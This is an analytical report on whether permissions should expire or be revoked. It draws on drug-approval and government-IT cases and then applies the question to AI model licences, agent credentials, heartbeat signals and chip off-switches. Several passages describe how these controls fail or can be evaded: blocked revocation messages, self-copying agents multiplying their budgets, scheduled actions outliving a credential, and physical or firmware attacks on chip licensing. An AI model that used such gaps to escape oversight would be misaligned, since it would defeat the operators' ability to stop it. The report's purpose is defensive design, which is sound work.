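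A European conditional approval lasts one year. The company applies for renewal six months before it expires, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has 90 days to give its opinion, and the European Commission decides. The committee has to confirm that the benefits still outweigh the risks, according to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* (2023). The regulation includes a continuation rule much like the American one because, according to EUR-Lex, a medicine should leave the market only on public-health grounds. A US accelerated approval has no end date and stands until the company gives it up or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraws it.

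Makena was a US injection meant to prevent premature births. Translarna was an EU treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Both drugs failed the studies meant to confirm their benefits.

| Step | Makena (US) | Translarna (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Early approval | 2011 | 31 July 2014 |
| Failure of a required study | 2019 | First study by 2016, second by 2023 |
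| First official recommendation to end approval | 2020 | 14 September 2023 |
| Hearing or re-examination | October 2022 | January, June and October 2024 |
| End of approval | 6 April 2023 | 28 March 2025 |

After a larger trial of Makena found no benefit, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it, and the manufacturer used its right to a hearing. The FDA announced that its commissioner and chief scientist had decided against the company and that the approval ended the same day. The agency acknowledged that distributors and clinics already had some of the drug, which the decision could not undo. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market, because other companies had given up once they knew the agency intended to act. In 2011 the FDA had withdrawn the cancer drug Avastin's approval for breast cancer against the maker's wishes,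 but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

Translarna's first failed study still suggested that the drug might help patients whose walking was already getting worse. EMA's *Translarna* (2016) records that the committee recommended renewal in November 2016 and asked for a second trial focused on those patients. That trial enrolled 360 boys, 185 of them in that group. After 72 weeks, the distance they could walk in six minutes had fallen by about 82 metres with the drug and 90 metres with a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.36).

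The company's best remaining evidence came from patient registries. Boys who took Translarna lost the ability to walk about 3.5 years later than untreated boys in another registry. The committee didn't accept this comparison because the untreated boys came from an earlier period, when general care was worse, and because the two groups differed in their mutations and possibly in their use of steroids (EMA, 2024). The committee consulted parents, whose sons had few other treatments, and still concluded that the drug's benefit was unproven.

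The committee recommended against renewal four times. The company asked for a re-examination after the first refusal and lost in January 2024. EMA convened a new group of neurologists after a court ruling that March, and in May the Commission returned the case with additional data from patients. The committee recommended refusal again in June, re-examined the case at the company's request, and confirmed its opinion in October, according to EMA's *Translarna*. The Commission followed its advice five months later, but PTC Therapeutics (2025), the manufacturer, reported that the Commission had pointed to legal routes for individual countries to keep supplying the drug.

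Expiry was faster than revocation when counted from the first official recommendation to end approval, with Translarna taking 18 months and Makena at least two years. But it was slower when counted from the first failed study, after which Translarna stayed approved for more than eight years, despite its one-year term, and Makena for about four. The continuation rule explains only the last 18 months of Translarna's delay. For most of the time before then, the committee had accepted a plausible reason to keep testing.

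Two cases aren't enough to tell which design works better. These two are well known because the companies fought, which most companies don't do. The drugs also treated different conditions, and the evidence against them emerged in different ways. A regulator might have taken just as long under the other system.

### What the larger counts show

*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont et al., 2026) followed 26 cancer medicines until the end of March 2025. Ten had moved to standard approval, 14 still had conditional approval and two had left the market. One of those two, the blood-cancer treatment belantamab mafodotin, lost its approval after the committee recommended against renewing it. The company behind the other drug withdrew it.

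Based on the dates in that study, the 26 drugs spent a combined 86 years or so under conditional approval, which implies around 70 annual renewals and a single refusal. The refusal rate *s* could still be high, since most of these renewals may have deserved approval. Companies typically had about four years to deliver their last required study, so many renewals came up before there was anything new to judge. But four of the 14 drugs still under conditional approval had passed the final due date for their studies.

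*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* counted 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had confirmed 102, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were undecided. The withdrawal rate was 19%, against 8% in Europe, but the American data start 25 years earlier and include a smaller share of undecided cases. Among decided cases, 23% of the American approvals and 17% of the European ones were withdrawn, a difference that means very little because only 12 European cases had been decided.

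Neither system withdraws approvals quickly. American cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal had lasted a median of 3.8 years. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, which covers all diseases, reports a median of almost ten years for withdrawn drugs that the agency had approved between 2002 and 2011. An overdue study can also go unnoticed when an approval has no end date. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found 67 US approvals still waiting for confirmation, 18 of them past the deadline for the required trial. In China, 4 of 78 were overdue, although many Chinese approvals may be newer.

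*The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that conditional approvals in Europe should be reversible but in practice "barely are", and uses the drug Translarna as an example. The European Commission has since refused to renew Translarna's approval, but one refusal in about 70 renewals is consistent with the paper's wider complaint. There is no good evidence so far that a one-year term removes more failed drugs than an approval with no end date, at least when a continuation rule protects the holder.

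Most withdrawals happen because the company gives in. Carpenter and Ezell suggest in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that this is likely because a drug company earns more from its newest products than its older ones and will need the same regulator's approval for the next one. Fighting over an old drug can lose it the regulator's goodwill. Large AI developers are in a similar position, perhaps more so, because a new model can make the last one obsolete within months. A company has more reason to fight if it has a single product or if its customers have built their work around an old model.

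### When thousands of certificates expire together

Medical devices in Europe show what can happen when a regulator gives everyone nearly the same end date. A 2017 regulation required manufacturers to have devices already on the market reassessed under stricter rules, and the old certificates were all due to expire by 26 May 2024. Only a few dozen notified bodies, mostly private organisations that governments approve to inspect products, could do the assessments.

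The European Commission counted about 22,800 old certificates in 2022, more than 17,000 of which were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and the notified bodies had issued just under 2,000 new certificates. Hospitals faced shortages of devices that nobody had found to be unsafe, because the notified bodies could not examine them in time.

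In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices, such as pacemakers, and to the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, the manufacturer had to apply for reassessment by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. It also couldn't significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device couldn't pose an unacceptable risk. Manufacturers that did nothing lost their certificates, so the original deadline still had some effect.

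The extension was reasonable given the circumstances in 2023. But it benefited manufacturers that had waited more than those that had paid for an early assessment, and it gave everyone a reason to doubt the next deadline. In 2024 the EU also postponed its deadlines for diagnostic tests. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit on device certificates with periodic reviews. Certificates would then no longer expire by default, and the system would rely more on revocation.

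### Government software that runs without approval

The US government has also required renewal for its own computer systems. Before an agency can use an information system, a senior official has to examine its security, accept the remaining risk and sign an authorisation to operate. For many years the White House budget office required agencies to repeat this process at least every three years.

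Inspectors have repeatedly found systems running after their authorisations had expired. The best-known case is at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 21 of its systems had needed a new authorisation that year and 11 of them were operating without a valid one. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting such systems down, but OPM kept them running. Its director later told Congress that she had considered the work that depended on them.

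In April 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) extended every system authorisation that had already expired or would expire by September 2016, because it planned to move its systems to a new network and didn't want to assess them twice. The extension put off the one procedure that required someone to look for weaknesses in those systems. That summer OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records on about 4 million people and background-check files on 21.5 million. Prompt reauthorisation might not have stopped them, since an official can sign an authorisation while accepting known weaknesses.

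These authorisations had a fixed term and, unlike a water permit, no rule that kept them valid after it ended. Expiry still failed to stop the systems, for two reasons. The servers never checked whether the authorisation was current, and the official who signed it belonged to the agency that needed the system. An inspector general could report the lapse to Congress but couldn't switch the systems off.

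In 2016 the budget office let agencies replace the fixed expiry date with continuous monitoring, in which automated tools check security and an official reviews the results as they come in. This can catch a new weakness sooner than a review every three years. But the system's authority no longer lapses on a set date, so protection again depends on someone noticing a problem and acting.

### Making a renewal that can be refused

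A regulator's staffing limits how often it can review licences. If it has *N* licences and can complete *C* reviews a year, the average time between reviews is at least *N*/*C* years, regardless of the licence term. Suppose it licenses 40 AI models for 90 days each, which means about 160 renewals a year. If a team needs three weeks for each review, it can finish roughly 16 a year, so the regulator needs ten teams. With five teams and a continuation rule, which keeps a licence valid until its renewal is decided, each 90-day licence would last about 180 days. Without that rule, the regulator would have to approve half of the renewals without review or let safe models stop operating.

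Spreading the end dates over the year would keep the teams evenly busy and avoid a rush like the one for medical devices. It would also make refusal easier, because officials would be turning down one applicant rather than shutting down an industry. Staggered dates help less when a few companies supply almost everyone. If thousands of hospitals and banks use the same model, refusing its licence could cause as much disruption as a mass expiry. The regulator would then need to know well before the end date whether those customers could switch.

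A renewal can also shift the burden of proof. In US agency hearings, the side asking for an order normally has to justify it, and that is usually the agency in a revocation and the applicant in a renewal. Translarna's renewal in 2016 suggests that this matters less when evidence is unclear and people badly want the product. The committee could have refused, but it gave the company another chance. A rule specifying in advance which test result would end the approval would leave a committee less room to do this, though it might also have cut off a drug that did help some patients.

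For AI, it is harder to say what the applicant should prove. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Drug regulators can also identify the product, because the molecule stays the same. The worst harms from an advanced AI model may be ones that nobody has yet learned to test for. A developer could hardly prove their absence, so in practice it would have to pass whatever tests existed at the time. If the developer had changed the model since the last review, the regulator would first have to decide whether to treat the application as a renewal or as a request for a new licence.

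The rule also has to cover what happens if the agency makes no decision. Letting the permit continue indefinitely protects the holder, but the agency faces no consequences for delay, which is how a five-year permit can last 28 years. If the permit lapses immediately, the holder and its customers bear all the consequences, even when the agency is at fault. As a compromise, a regulator could let an expired AI licence continue for one more term, but only for the version of the model it had already reviewed. The licence would then end unless an official signed a renewal. This would give the company and anyone who relied on the model a reason to press for a decision.

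## Choosing how long a permission lasts

A long term leaves a bad permission in force for longer, while a short one requires more reviews and causes more accidental lapses. The simple model below is original to this report and doesn't come from a published study. It compares revocation and expiry by average exposure, which is the average time that use continues after the permission should have ended.

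### Average exposure under each design

Suppose an official decides to revoke a permission. With probability *q* the order takes effect, after a delivery delay *L*. Otherwise the use continues for *R*, the life that the permission has left. The average exposure is

*E*<sub>rev</sub> = *qL* + (1 − *q*)*R*

If nine in ten revocation orders take effect, each after one day, and the permission has 180 days left, the permission lasts an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 180 = 18.9 days after an order. The one order in ten that fails accounts for 18 of those days. Delivering orders within an hour would save less than a day, whereas raising *q*, the share of orders that take effect, to 0.99 would cut the average to 2.8 days.

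Now suppose the permission can end only by expiry, with a term *T*. The day on which it ought to end is equally likely to fall anywhere in the term, so on average half a term remains. The grantor then refuses the renewal with probability *s*. If it wrongly approves, the use continues for another full term and the grantor gets another chance. On average there are (1 − *s*)/*s* wrongful approvals before the first refusal, so

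*E*<sub>exp</sub> = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *s*)/*s*

With a one-year term and a 20% chance that the grantor refuses a renewal it should refuse (*s* = 0.2), the grantor wrongly approves four renewals on average, and average exposure is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 years. If the grantor always refuses when it should, average exposure is half a term, so any term under about 38 days leaves less exposure than revocation, which leaves 18.9 days.

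| Refusal rate *s* | Average exposure with a one-year term | Longest term that beats 18.9 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 38 days |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 13 days |
| 0.2 | 4.5 years | 4 days |
| 0.05 | 19.5 years | 1 day |

Averages can hide long tails. When *s* is 0.2, about one bad permission in ten survives ten renewals in a row.

### Where the model is weak

Both formulas count from when the official already has grounds to end the permission. If discovering the problem takes *D* days, a permission ended by revocation lasts *D* days longer. With *D* = 30 and the other numbers unchanged, the total for revocation is 48.9 days, and expiry does better with any term under about 98 days, if the renewal review is certain to find the fault.

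The model also assumes that use stops on the end date. Under a continuation rule, *T* should be the actual interval between decisions, not the term printed on the licence.

The least realistic assumption is that *s* stays the same however short the term is. More frequent reviews leave less time for each one. If a yearly review catches half of the permissions that ought to end, exposure is 18 months. If the same staff review every month instead, and each review is a twelfth as likely to catch such a permission, exposure rises to about 23 months. A shorter term helps only if *s* falls clearly more slowly than the term does.

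Nobody has good estimates of either probability for AI. On the web, *q* ranges from nearly 1 to zero, depending on who controls the network. Drug regulators' records show how many renewals they refused, but not how many they should have refused.

### Using both designs changes the best term

When a permission has an end date and the grantor can also revoke it, expiry matters only if the revocation fails. As long as *L* is short compared with *T*, average exposure is roughly

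*E*<sub>both</sub> = *qL* + (1 − *q*) × *T*(1/*s* − 1/2)

With *q* = 0.9, *L* = 1 day and *s* = 0.5, shortening the term from 90 days to 30 cuts exposure by 9 days, from 14.4 to 5.4. Without revocation, the same change would cut exposure by 90 days, from 135 to 45. A grantor with a dependable way to revoke therefore gains much less from short terms.

This formula treats the two failures as independent, so it often underestimates the chance that both will happen. An official who is afraid to revoke a permission may also be afraid to refuse its renewal. A company that ignores a revocation order may also ignore an end date.

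### What short terms cost

Suppose 1,000 holders renew every week, and one renewal in 1,000 fails by accident. That causes about 52 wrongful lapses a year. With the same failure rate, daily renewal would cause 365 and yearly renewal would cause one. Whether 52 is tolerable depends on how long each lapse lasts and what stops working during it. A marketing agent can wait an hour for a new credential, but a hospital system may not be able to.

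Starting renewal early reduces accidental expiry, because it leaves time to retry if the first attempt fails. Two designs for AI agents include a similar margin. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), each agent sends a regular signal called a heartbeat, and the server lists the agent as unreachable only after 2.5 intervals without one, which allows for one lost message and some delay. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), supercomputer nodes must keep renewing their leases, and the time limit is long enough that a working node's lease can't expire between renewals.

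By the same rule, the holder of a weekly permission should try to renew it every two or three days. If each attempt failed independently one time in 1,000, a second attempt would cut the 52 wrongful lapses a year to about one in 19 years. But real failures cluster, and an outage of more than a week at the issuer would block every attempt and cause all 1,000 permissions to lapse.

A designer can also set the cost of renewals against the cost of exposure. Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, including the risk of a wrongful lapse. Let *a* be the chance that a permission goes bad in a given year, and *h* the harm done by each day of exposure. With expiry alone, the yearly cost per holder is *ahT*(1/*s* − 1/2) + 365*c*/*T*, which is lowest when

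*T* = √(365*c* / [*ah*(1/*s* − 1/2)])

In an invented example, a renewal costs $2,000, one permission in ten goes bad each year, a day of exposure does $10,000 of harm, and *s* is 0.5. The cheapest term is then 22 days. The estimate needn't be precise, since any term from two to five weeks costs at most about 11% more than the minimum. Because the formula takes a square root, quadrupling the daily harm only halves the cheapest term. If revocation also works nine times in ten, the harm from long terms falls by nine-tenths and the cheapest term rises to about 70 days.

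This method suits harms that someone can price and pay for. If the harm could be catastrophic, the designer should start from the longest exposure that anyone could accept, not from an average.

### The effect on investment

Short terms also discourage investment. If a project has a 95% chance of renewal each year, its chance of getting through five renewals is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. Suppose it costs $100 million to build and earns $25 million, after running costs, in the year following each renewal. If all five renewals were certain, the project would earn $125 million, a profit of $25 million. At 95%, expected earnings fall to about $107 million and expected profit to about $7 million, before interest on any loan. Many companies would not build it, and others would choose projects that pay back sooner.

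The number of renewals matters as much as the risk in each. A project with a 5% risk of ending at each quarterly renewal would have only a 36% chance of lasting five years.

One reply is that some of this caution is desirable. If regulators refuse renewals only for dangerous models, investors will put less money into models that are likely to be dangerous. But this argument holds only if companies can predict what will lead to a refusal. A developer can reduce a 5% risk of refusal by working to pass a published safety test, but if the risk depends on the next election, it only raises the developer's cost of capital.

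A permission without an end date is also less secure than the calculation implies, because it may still be revocable at any time, as US export licences are. A company might prefer a three-year permission, during which the regulator can intervene only if there is serious danger, over an indefinite one that an official can withdraw tomorrow.

The objection is strongest for assets that take many years to pay for themselves, such as data centres and power supplies. A model may earn most of its income before its successor replaces it, so a one-year licence can cover much of its useful life. If the model loses its licence, the data centre can run a different model. A regulator could therefore give the data centre a long permission and the model a short one.

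A regulator could also separate the legal licence from the technical credential. A company might hold a five-year licence while its servers need a new key every week. The regulator's system would issue each key automatically unless the company had failed one of a few listed conditions. Investors could then plan around the five years. People would still have to review the model's safety, but less often than the keys are renewed.

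### How much an agent can do in a minute

The permissions discussed so far last for days or years, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage in a minute. A person making one request a second can make 60 before a one-minute credential expires, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four ways to end an agent's permission. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, wrote a simulation that divides time into equal steps called ticks. In the fastest of its three scenarios, one agent updates sales records at 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes its permission at tick 0. The simulation counts the operations that still go through after that.

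| Strategy | What sets the maximum | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Timed lease of 60 ticks | Speed × term | 6,000 |
| Check with the issuer every 23 ticks | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Prompt revocation, delivered in 5 ticks | Speed × delivery delay | 500 |
| Budget of 50 operations | The budget | 50 |

All ten runs of each strategy gave the same result because the agent's speed never varied. The runs confirm the multiplication but aren't evidence of how real systems fail. The second row also has a small advantage because it allows one tick of network delay, while the third allows five. With five ticks, the second row's figure would be 2,800.

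Prompt revocation beat the timed lease because every message arrived quickly. In the model above, *q* was 1 and *L* was 5 ticks, while the lease still had all 60 ticks to run. If the revocation had come at a random moment, the lease would have allowed about 3,000 operations on average, still six times as many as revocation. If each lost message left the agent with access for 3,600 ticks, revocation would beat the 60-tick lease only when more than 98.5% of messages arrived.

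All four strategies also start with a decision to revoke. The budget stopped the agent after 50 operations because the issuer already knew not to renew it. An issuer that hadn't noticed anything wrong would have renewed the budget twice per tick, and the agent would have kept going.

### Limits by count

A faster agent can do more damage before a time limit expires, whereas a limit on the number of operations caps the damage at any speed. An operation budget slows the agent, because it has to contact the issuer each time the budget runs out. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations require contacting the issuer with a budget of 50, and 10% with a budget of 10. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time.

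A budget loses its advantage when agents are slow. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten agents in a payment system each act on about half of the ticks. On average, prompt revocation allowed 15 unauthorised operations, a timed lease allowed 30, and a 60-operation budget allowed 32. The lease benefited from having only 20 ticks left when the revocation came, but the budget still has a real weakness here because it sets no time limit. An agent that makes one payment a day could keep using a budget of 50 payments for seven weeks. A permission for an agent should therefore have both a time limit and an operation budget, and end when either runs out.

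A count also treats all operations alike. Parakhin points out that an attacker who controls the agent could pick the most damaging 50, and a single command can delete a database. Where possible, the budget should count whatever does the harm, such as dollars spent, records deleted or messages sent to outsiders. (A chip can meter computation in the same way.)

Operations that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, names limits on combined actions as one of the two main remaining gaps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a partial remedy called Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's actions during a session and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee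 assumes that somebody has listed the right combinations and that the system checks requests one at a time.

Agents that copy themselves can also multiply a budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified versions of itself. If each version inherits the limit, the two can spend 200 units between them. Restoring an agent from a backup can have a similar effect, because the restored agent may regain budget it had already spent.

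Their solution is a central ledger outside the agents' control. When an agent splits, the ledger divides the unspent budget between the copies and shuts off the original in the same step that activates the copies. It treats a restored agent as a new one and doesn't give back the budget that the old one spent. A prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases, which the researchers chose themselves. The ledger can limit only actions that have to pass through it.

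### Whether the revocation arrived

Revocation works better than a timed lease only when its messages arrive, so a designer needs to know how many do. An acknowledgement is poor evidence that a message has arrived. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with 16 cloud machines. Eight were gateways, which check an agent's permission before it can use a tool. Two others received revocations, and each passed them on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver's link to its gateways.

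That receiver still acknowledged each revocation and stored it safely, so the sender had good reason to think the agent had lost access. Its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls in every trial, and each of those calls changed a file or a database. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused all the calls. The failure rate was 50% because the researchers blocked half of the gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults occur. The experiment does show that *q* should be measured at the enforcement point, by trying to use the revoked permission.

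A further test used a live agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, that could react to what happened. When revocation worked, the agent went on to make 31 calls, all of which failed. When the revocation didn't reach the gateways, the agent went on to make 344 calls and caused 145 changes.

The same study modelled ten ways of withdrawing access across 1,000 gateways. A 60-second expiry did not meet the researchers' requirements, in part because it produces no record that a withdrawal took effect. This is a disadvantage for anyone who has to prove to an auditor when access ended. The best method sent each revocation directly and let gateways retrieve missed messages from other sources. But when the model blocked half of the direct messages, retrieving them exceeded the researchers' limit on network traffic.

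A service can avoid relying on such messages by asking the issuer about every action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares this live check with five-minute tokens that the issuer can decline to refresh. It favors the live check in most cases, because networks are nearly always available and the delay is small. This makes sense for fast agents, because an agent making 100 calls a second could make 30,000 before a five-minute token expires. But the live check is better only if the service refuses the action when the check can't be completed, which web browsers didn't do.

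### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Another approach is to make the term so short that nobody needs to send a revocation message. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies this to a main agent that directs many sub-agents. The main agent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each sub-agent must attach a recent one to every request. The receiving service checks the heartbeat's signature and compares its age against its own clock, without contacting anyone. This resembles must-staple for web certificates, except that the proof lasts 30 seconds instead of a week.

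If the operator shuts down the main agent, the heartbeats stop and every sub-agent soon loses access, whether or not it cooperates. The longest exposure is

*W* + Δ + ε

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ the interval between heartbeats and ε the largest difference between the clocks. With *W* = 30 seconds, Δ = 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. An ordinary access token that lasts an hour can leave 3,600 seconds, so Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement. Most of that comes from comparing a very short term with a long one. Against five-minute certificates, the gain is between seven- and eightfold.

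Deochake also ran five sub-agents on GPT-4o-mini and stopped the agent that directed them. With one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more calls in the 45-second test and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then no more. Even 48 calls may be too many if each one moves money, so a heartbeat works best with a budget.

A short window also causes wrongful refusals. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services refused 1.11% of legitimate requests with a 10-second window and 0.15% with a 30-second window. If no heartbeats get through for 40 seconds, all the sub-agents stop, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. The operator can issue heartbeats in advance or allow a grace period, but both let a stopped agent's sub-agents keep working longer.

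Heartbeats don't help until someone decides to stop the main agent. If that decision takes ten minutes, the 40 seconds hardly matter. Heartbeats also fail if a thief gets the key used to sign them, because the thief can then produce valid heartbeats until the services reject that key. To make the services reject it, the operator again depends on delivering a revocation.

### Delegated and delayed work

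An agent may hold permission from several sources, in which case it keeps that permission until the last grant expires. Suppose agents A and B have each authorised agent C, and C has authorised D. If A's grant lasts a day and B's lasts a month, C can work for a month. But if D's authority depends on a single chain of grants, D loses it as soon as any grant in the chain expires.

Revocation has to stop the agents that could trace their authority to a valid source before the withdrawal and no longer can. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that two common methods fail to do this. If A withdraws its grant, a system that cuts off C and everything below it also stops work that B still authorises. If A's grant was the only one and D belongs to another organisation, a system that checks only its own records stops C but misses D.

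Handling withdrawals one at a time can also fail. If A and B withdraw together and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other grant still supports C, so it stops nothing. The researchers recorded 500 runs of multi-agent workflows and found 320 cases in which cutting off everything below a withdrawn grant would have stopped a shared agent that still had valid permission.

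Work that an agent has started can outlast any term. An agent with a five-minute credential can schedule a payment for next week, and the payment will go through unless the bank checks again. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a message waits in a queue while the user changes the recipient or withdraws approval. The exposure from a short credential therefore lasts for its term plus the longest delay the agent can build into an action.

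Expiry alone doesn't show the grantor whether actions the agent scheduled earlier are still pending. In their paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang used the example of a queued message to show that such actions can remain even when the usual signs indicate a successful stop. Their protocol therefore reports "unknown" when a provider can't confirm that nothing is pending, and it never counts a timeout as success. A grantor that can't get this confirmation should forbid the agent to schedule actions for after its permission expires.

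### A procedure for choosing a term

The following steps apply to an agent's credential as well as to a licence for a model, though the units differ.

1. Choose the unit that tracks the harm. For a model licence this is usually days. For an agent it is usually money, records or operations, with a time limit as well.
2. Set the largest average exposure *X* that is acceptable, and check separately that the worst case is bearable.
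3. Measure *q* and *L* by revoking a test permission and trying to use it, including while someone deliberately blocks the messages. Add the time it takes to discover a problem.
4. Estimate *s* by sending reviewers some test applications that they ought to refuse. If nobody has done this, assume a low number.
5. Work out the longest term that keeps average exposure within *X*. With expiry alone it is *X*/(1/*s* − 1/2). If revocation also works, it is (*X* − *qL*)/[(1 − *q*)(1/*s* − 1/2)].
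6. Count the renewals that this term requires, and compare them with the number that staff can examine properly. Then multiply the renewals by the accidental failure rate to get the number of wrongful lapses.
7. If the term is too short for the reviewers or for investors, split the permission. Use a longer licence that people review and a short credential that a program renews, and give fast agents a budget too.

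For example, a regulator might license 40 models and accept an average exposure of 30 days. Each of its review teams can complete 16 reviews a year, and *s* is 0.5. If the regulator relies on expiry alone, the longest term it can set is 20 days, which requires 730 reviews a year and 46 teams. If revocation works nine times in ten and takes a day, the term can be 194 days, which requires about 75 reviews a year and five teams.

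If revocation were made dependable, the regulator would therefore need 41 fewer teams, but it would rely on the estimate of *q*. If revocation did not work at all, the average exposure under the 194-day term would be 291 days. The regulator should repeat the test in step 3 regularly and shorten the term if the result gets worse.

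## AI chips and compute access that need a fresh licence

The owner of an AI chip can block an order to stop, so the main designs for a remote off-switch use expiry. Under these designs, the chip runs only while it has a recent licence signed by the regulator.

### Why a stop signal isn't enough

An owner can block a stop command by unplugging a cable, but getting past an expired licence requires a new one, which can't be made without the regulator's private key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls licence expiry a dead man's switch, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot comes off it. He notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

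The argument holds only if the key stays secret and the chip rejects any licence that it has already used or that belongs to another chip. The chip's meter must also be accurate, and the owner must be unable to skip the licence check or rewire the chip to bypass it. The regulator must also be willing to withhold the next licence.

An expiring licence is the better design only when the chip's owner resists, because a cooperative cloud company can switch off its chips the same day. Petrie considers direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward approach, and proposes off-switches mainly for stolen chips and chips in places with little oversight.

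### A licence checked by firmware

Researchers at two US think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, proposed "offline licensing" for AI chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so owners could install it on chips they already have. The chip doesn't need a network connection, because the owner can email the chip's identity number to the regulator and load the licence by hand.

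Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has a licence number and lets that chip run for a set number of clock cycles.

1. On starting up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version isn't older than the minimum allowed.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence. The regulator's signature must be valid, the chip's identity must match, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
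3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. For a chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, that gives

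10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The licence therefore lasts about a week if the chip runs continuously. Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track running time and every AI chip can count them. In this version, turning the chip off forfeits any unused cycles.

The chip's memory can limit how short a licence's term can be. To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip could record each one by permanently burning fuses, which are tiny links in its circuitry. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If it had room to record 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days, even if the regulator wanted weekly reviews.

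According to Petrie, public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already had the necessary security features. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He acknowledged that the design is open to physical attacks, though he expected these to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

A more ordinary risk is that the manufacturer signs a flawed version of the firmware, which any chip that still accepts that version can run indefinitely. Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021, when it accidentally released a driver that removed its own limit on cryptocurrency mining from one model of graphics card.

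Owners of existing chips could also decline the update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future export licences. That might persuade a large cloud company, but someone with smuggled chips has neither to lose.

### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 design builds the check into the chip's circuits, so it can protect only future chips. It scatters thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right.

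A block's allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator, and the regulator returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

The random number removes the need to record used licences, because each licence works only with the number it was issued for. With 128 bits, the chance of a repeat is negligible even after trillions of licences. The block stores only the regulator's public key, so the chip contains no secret worth extracting. The random number doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so the regulator needs another way to link requests to registered chips, such as inspections or a separate chip identity.

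Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one flaw. Petrie argues that this design gives the defender the advantage, since an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. His argument is convincing for attacks on one block at a time, but a flaw that all the blocks share could let an attacker disable them together. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that rely on a long secret shared with the regulator instead of cryptography. Each licence for such a block reveals part of the secret, so he suggests issuing those licences monthly instead of daily.

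The blocks would take up little of the chip: at 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Issuing the licences would take more work. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed daily, would need 10 billion signatures a day, close to the 12 billion OCSP queries a day that Let's Encrypt was answering before it stopped offering the service. That load is manageable, but someone would have to keep the licensing service running without long interruptions.

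### Licences for particular uses

Both of these designs switch the whole chip on or off. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposed by Petrie and colleagues could instead require a licence only for certain uses, such as a very large training run. The AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the keys inside.

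To measure a training run spread over many chips, each chip's second processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how much computation they took. Other processors would add up the receipts and block further work once the total passed the limit. The second processor could also stop the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, and the rule-makers could shorten that interval in a crisis.

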